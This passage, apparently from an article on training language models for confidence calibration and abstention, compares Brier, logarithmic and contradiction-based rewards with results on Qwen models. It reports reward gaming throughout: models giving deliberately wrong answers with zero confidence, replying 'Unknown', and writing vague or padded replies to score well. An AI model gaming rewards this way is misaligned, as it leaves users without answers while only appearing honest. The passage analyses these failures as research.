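This reward is closely related to the open rubric. Stating a confidence of 60% is like committing to answer at every threshold below 60% and abstain at every threshold above it. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* proves that averaging the scores over all thresholds, with any positive weights, gives a reward that favours both accuracy and honest confidence. Weighting each threshold *t* by 2(1 − *t*) gives the Brier version. The model gets feedback about many penalties at once, so nobody has to choose one before training.

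The balance between the two parts matters. If *k* is the weight on the Brier penalty, a model that states its true confidence *p* can expect *p* − *kp*(1 − *p*) points. It can also deliberately give a wrong answer with 0% confidence, which always earns zero.

| Chance of being right | Correctness only | Correctness with Brier penalty, *k* = 1 | Correctness with Brier penalty, *k* = 2 | Brier penalty only |
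|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.16 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.48 | −0.16 |

With a weight of 1 or less, trying to answer is never worse than giving a deliberately wrong answer. With a weight of 2, the deliberately wrong answer is better whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. With the Brier penalty alone, it is better unless the attempt is certain to be right.

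In the same paper, researchers trained Qwen2.5 3B with these rewards. In one test, the model answered questions about short texts, some of which the researchers had removed. On the hardest of these questions, it got 21.0% right after training on correctness alone, 20.3% with a Brier weight of 1, and 9.6% with a weight of 2. On DeepMath, a collection of math problems, a weight of 2 reduced accuracy on the easiest problems from 53% to zero. With the Brier penalty alone, accuracy was close to zero on every dataset. Some replies were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't answer the question.

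The gaming didn't always happen. On BigMath, another mathematics collection, a weight of 2 lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A developer who tested only on BigMath might conclude that the reward was safe.

Logarithmic penalties are riskier because a confident error can lose an unlimited number of points. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a model may therefore learn to give wrong answers and state almost no confidence in them. This incentive disappears if the scoring limits how extreme the stated confidence can be and gives the logarithmic term a small enough weight.

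Giving the Brier penalty a weight of 1 improves calibration with little loss of accuracy. On BigMath, Qwen2.5 3B was overconfident when trained on correctness alone and well calibrated when the penalty was added. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* compares the same two rewards on a larger model, Qwen3-8B. Adding the penalty raised accuracy from 50% to 55% on medical diagnosis, but lowered it from 19% to 17% on questions with missing texts and from 29% to 27% on programming tasks.

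Che and colleagues recommend this approach because the model never learns to stay silent. The application can show or withhold each answer afterwards, using whatever threshold suits the user. They also recommend giving correctness more weight than the Brier penalty. With equal weights, the expected reward is *p*², which hardly rises as *p* increases from near zero, so the model gets little reward for improving on its hardest questions.

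After the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model this way, its confidence was high enough to answer 98% of the questions it should have been able to answer. Training with abstention as an option had kept it from answering the same questions for thousands of steps. However, the researchers used a small added component to read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the result doesn't show that having the model write "80%" would work as well.

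### When "I don't know" earns full marks

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, went further and gave an abstention the same reward as a right answer. Their method, Binary RAR, retrieves web pages related to the prompt and has a judge model look for contradictions between those pages and the reply. The reward is 1 if the judge finds none and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it always gets a reward of 1.

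A model optimized only for this reward could abstain every time. The main safeguard is the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which counts against abandoning right answers the model already gives. When the researchers set this penalty too low, the model learned to write very short, uninformative replies. When they made the penalty three times as large, its replies stayed informative.

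Qwen3-8B's results on GPQA and on PopQA, a test of short facts, show the loss in accuracy. In both tests, the prompt told the model to say "I don't know" when it was uncertain.

| Test | Right / wrong / abstained before | Right / wrong / abstained after | Right when it had to answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 20.4% / 71.2% / 8.4% | 18.0% / 26.8% / 55.2% | 20.2% → 20.6% |
| GPQA | 48.8% / 50.0% / 1.2% | 44.2% / 28.3% / 27.5% | 48.2% → 48.8% |

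The "before" figures for right answers and abstentions are calculated from the error rate and the accuracy of attempted answers that Chen and colleagues report. On PopQA, the model gave 2.4 fewer right answers and 44.4 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, which raises its score if each wrong answer loses more than about 0.05 points. On GPQA, it gave 4.6 fewer right answers and 21.7 fewer wrong ones, so the penalty must be more than about 0.2 points for its score to rise.

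The last column shows that the model did as well as before training when the prompt required an answer, so it hadn't forgotten anything. Open rubrics are meant to encourage a model to abstain when the prompt allows it and guess when the prompt calls for a guess, as this one did.

Binary RAR also works on longer texts, where a model can mix true and false claims. Before training, Qwen3-8B made about 30 claims per short biography, of which 8.8 were correct. After training, it made 13.6, of which 8.6 were correct. The number of false claims therefore fell by about three-quarters, while the number of correct ones barely changed.

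Models rewarded for the share of their claims that were correct became more evasive. They wrote vague, trivially true statements or added true but irrelevant facts. With the all-or-nothing reward, padding can't make up for an error, because a reply with one contradiction loses the whole reward. But under either rule, a model can always safely leave things out, so both need something else to keep replies useful.

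### Do users want a model that abstains?

A company might accept all this and still prefer a model that answers, because people may otherwise switch to a chatbot that does. The consistency check raised GPT-5's abstentions on SimpleQA from 7 to 44 per 100 questions, so someone who asked those questions would get no answer almost half the time.

The scoring rules above treat an abstention as neutral, but it can waste a user's time. Suppose that an abstention costs the user *b* points and an error costs *L*, on a scale where a right answer is worth 1. For every 100 questions, the check loses 7 right answers, prevents 30 errors and adds 37 abstentions, so it changes the total by

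30*L* − 7 − 37*b*.

If *L* is 1, the check is worthwhile unless an abstention loses more than about 0.6 points. If *L* is only 0.25, as it might be for someone looking for ideas to verify later, that limit falls to about 0.01 points. Both kinds of user can be right about what they want, and a single default can't suit both.

Preference scores can hide the harm that errors do. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on a judge model's rating of overall quality, the share of false claims in its long replies rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. Zhou and colleagues' preference data also suggest that human raters somewhat dislike hedges.

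But admitting doubt doesn't always make replies less popular. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model approximates people's preferences between replies, Qwen3-8B's length-adjusted win rate was 54.7% before training with Binary RAR and 53.9% afterwards. Most of these prompts ask for help with a task rather than for an obscure fact, so the model can leave out a doubtful detail without refusing the request. A user who asks only for that detail notices the abstention much more.
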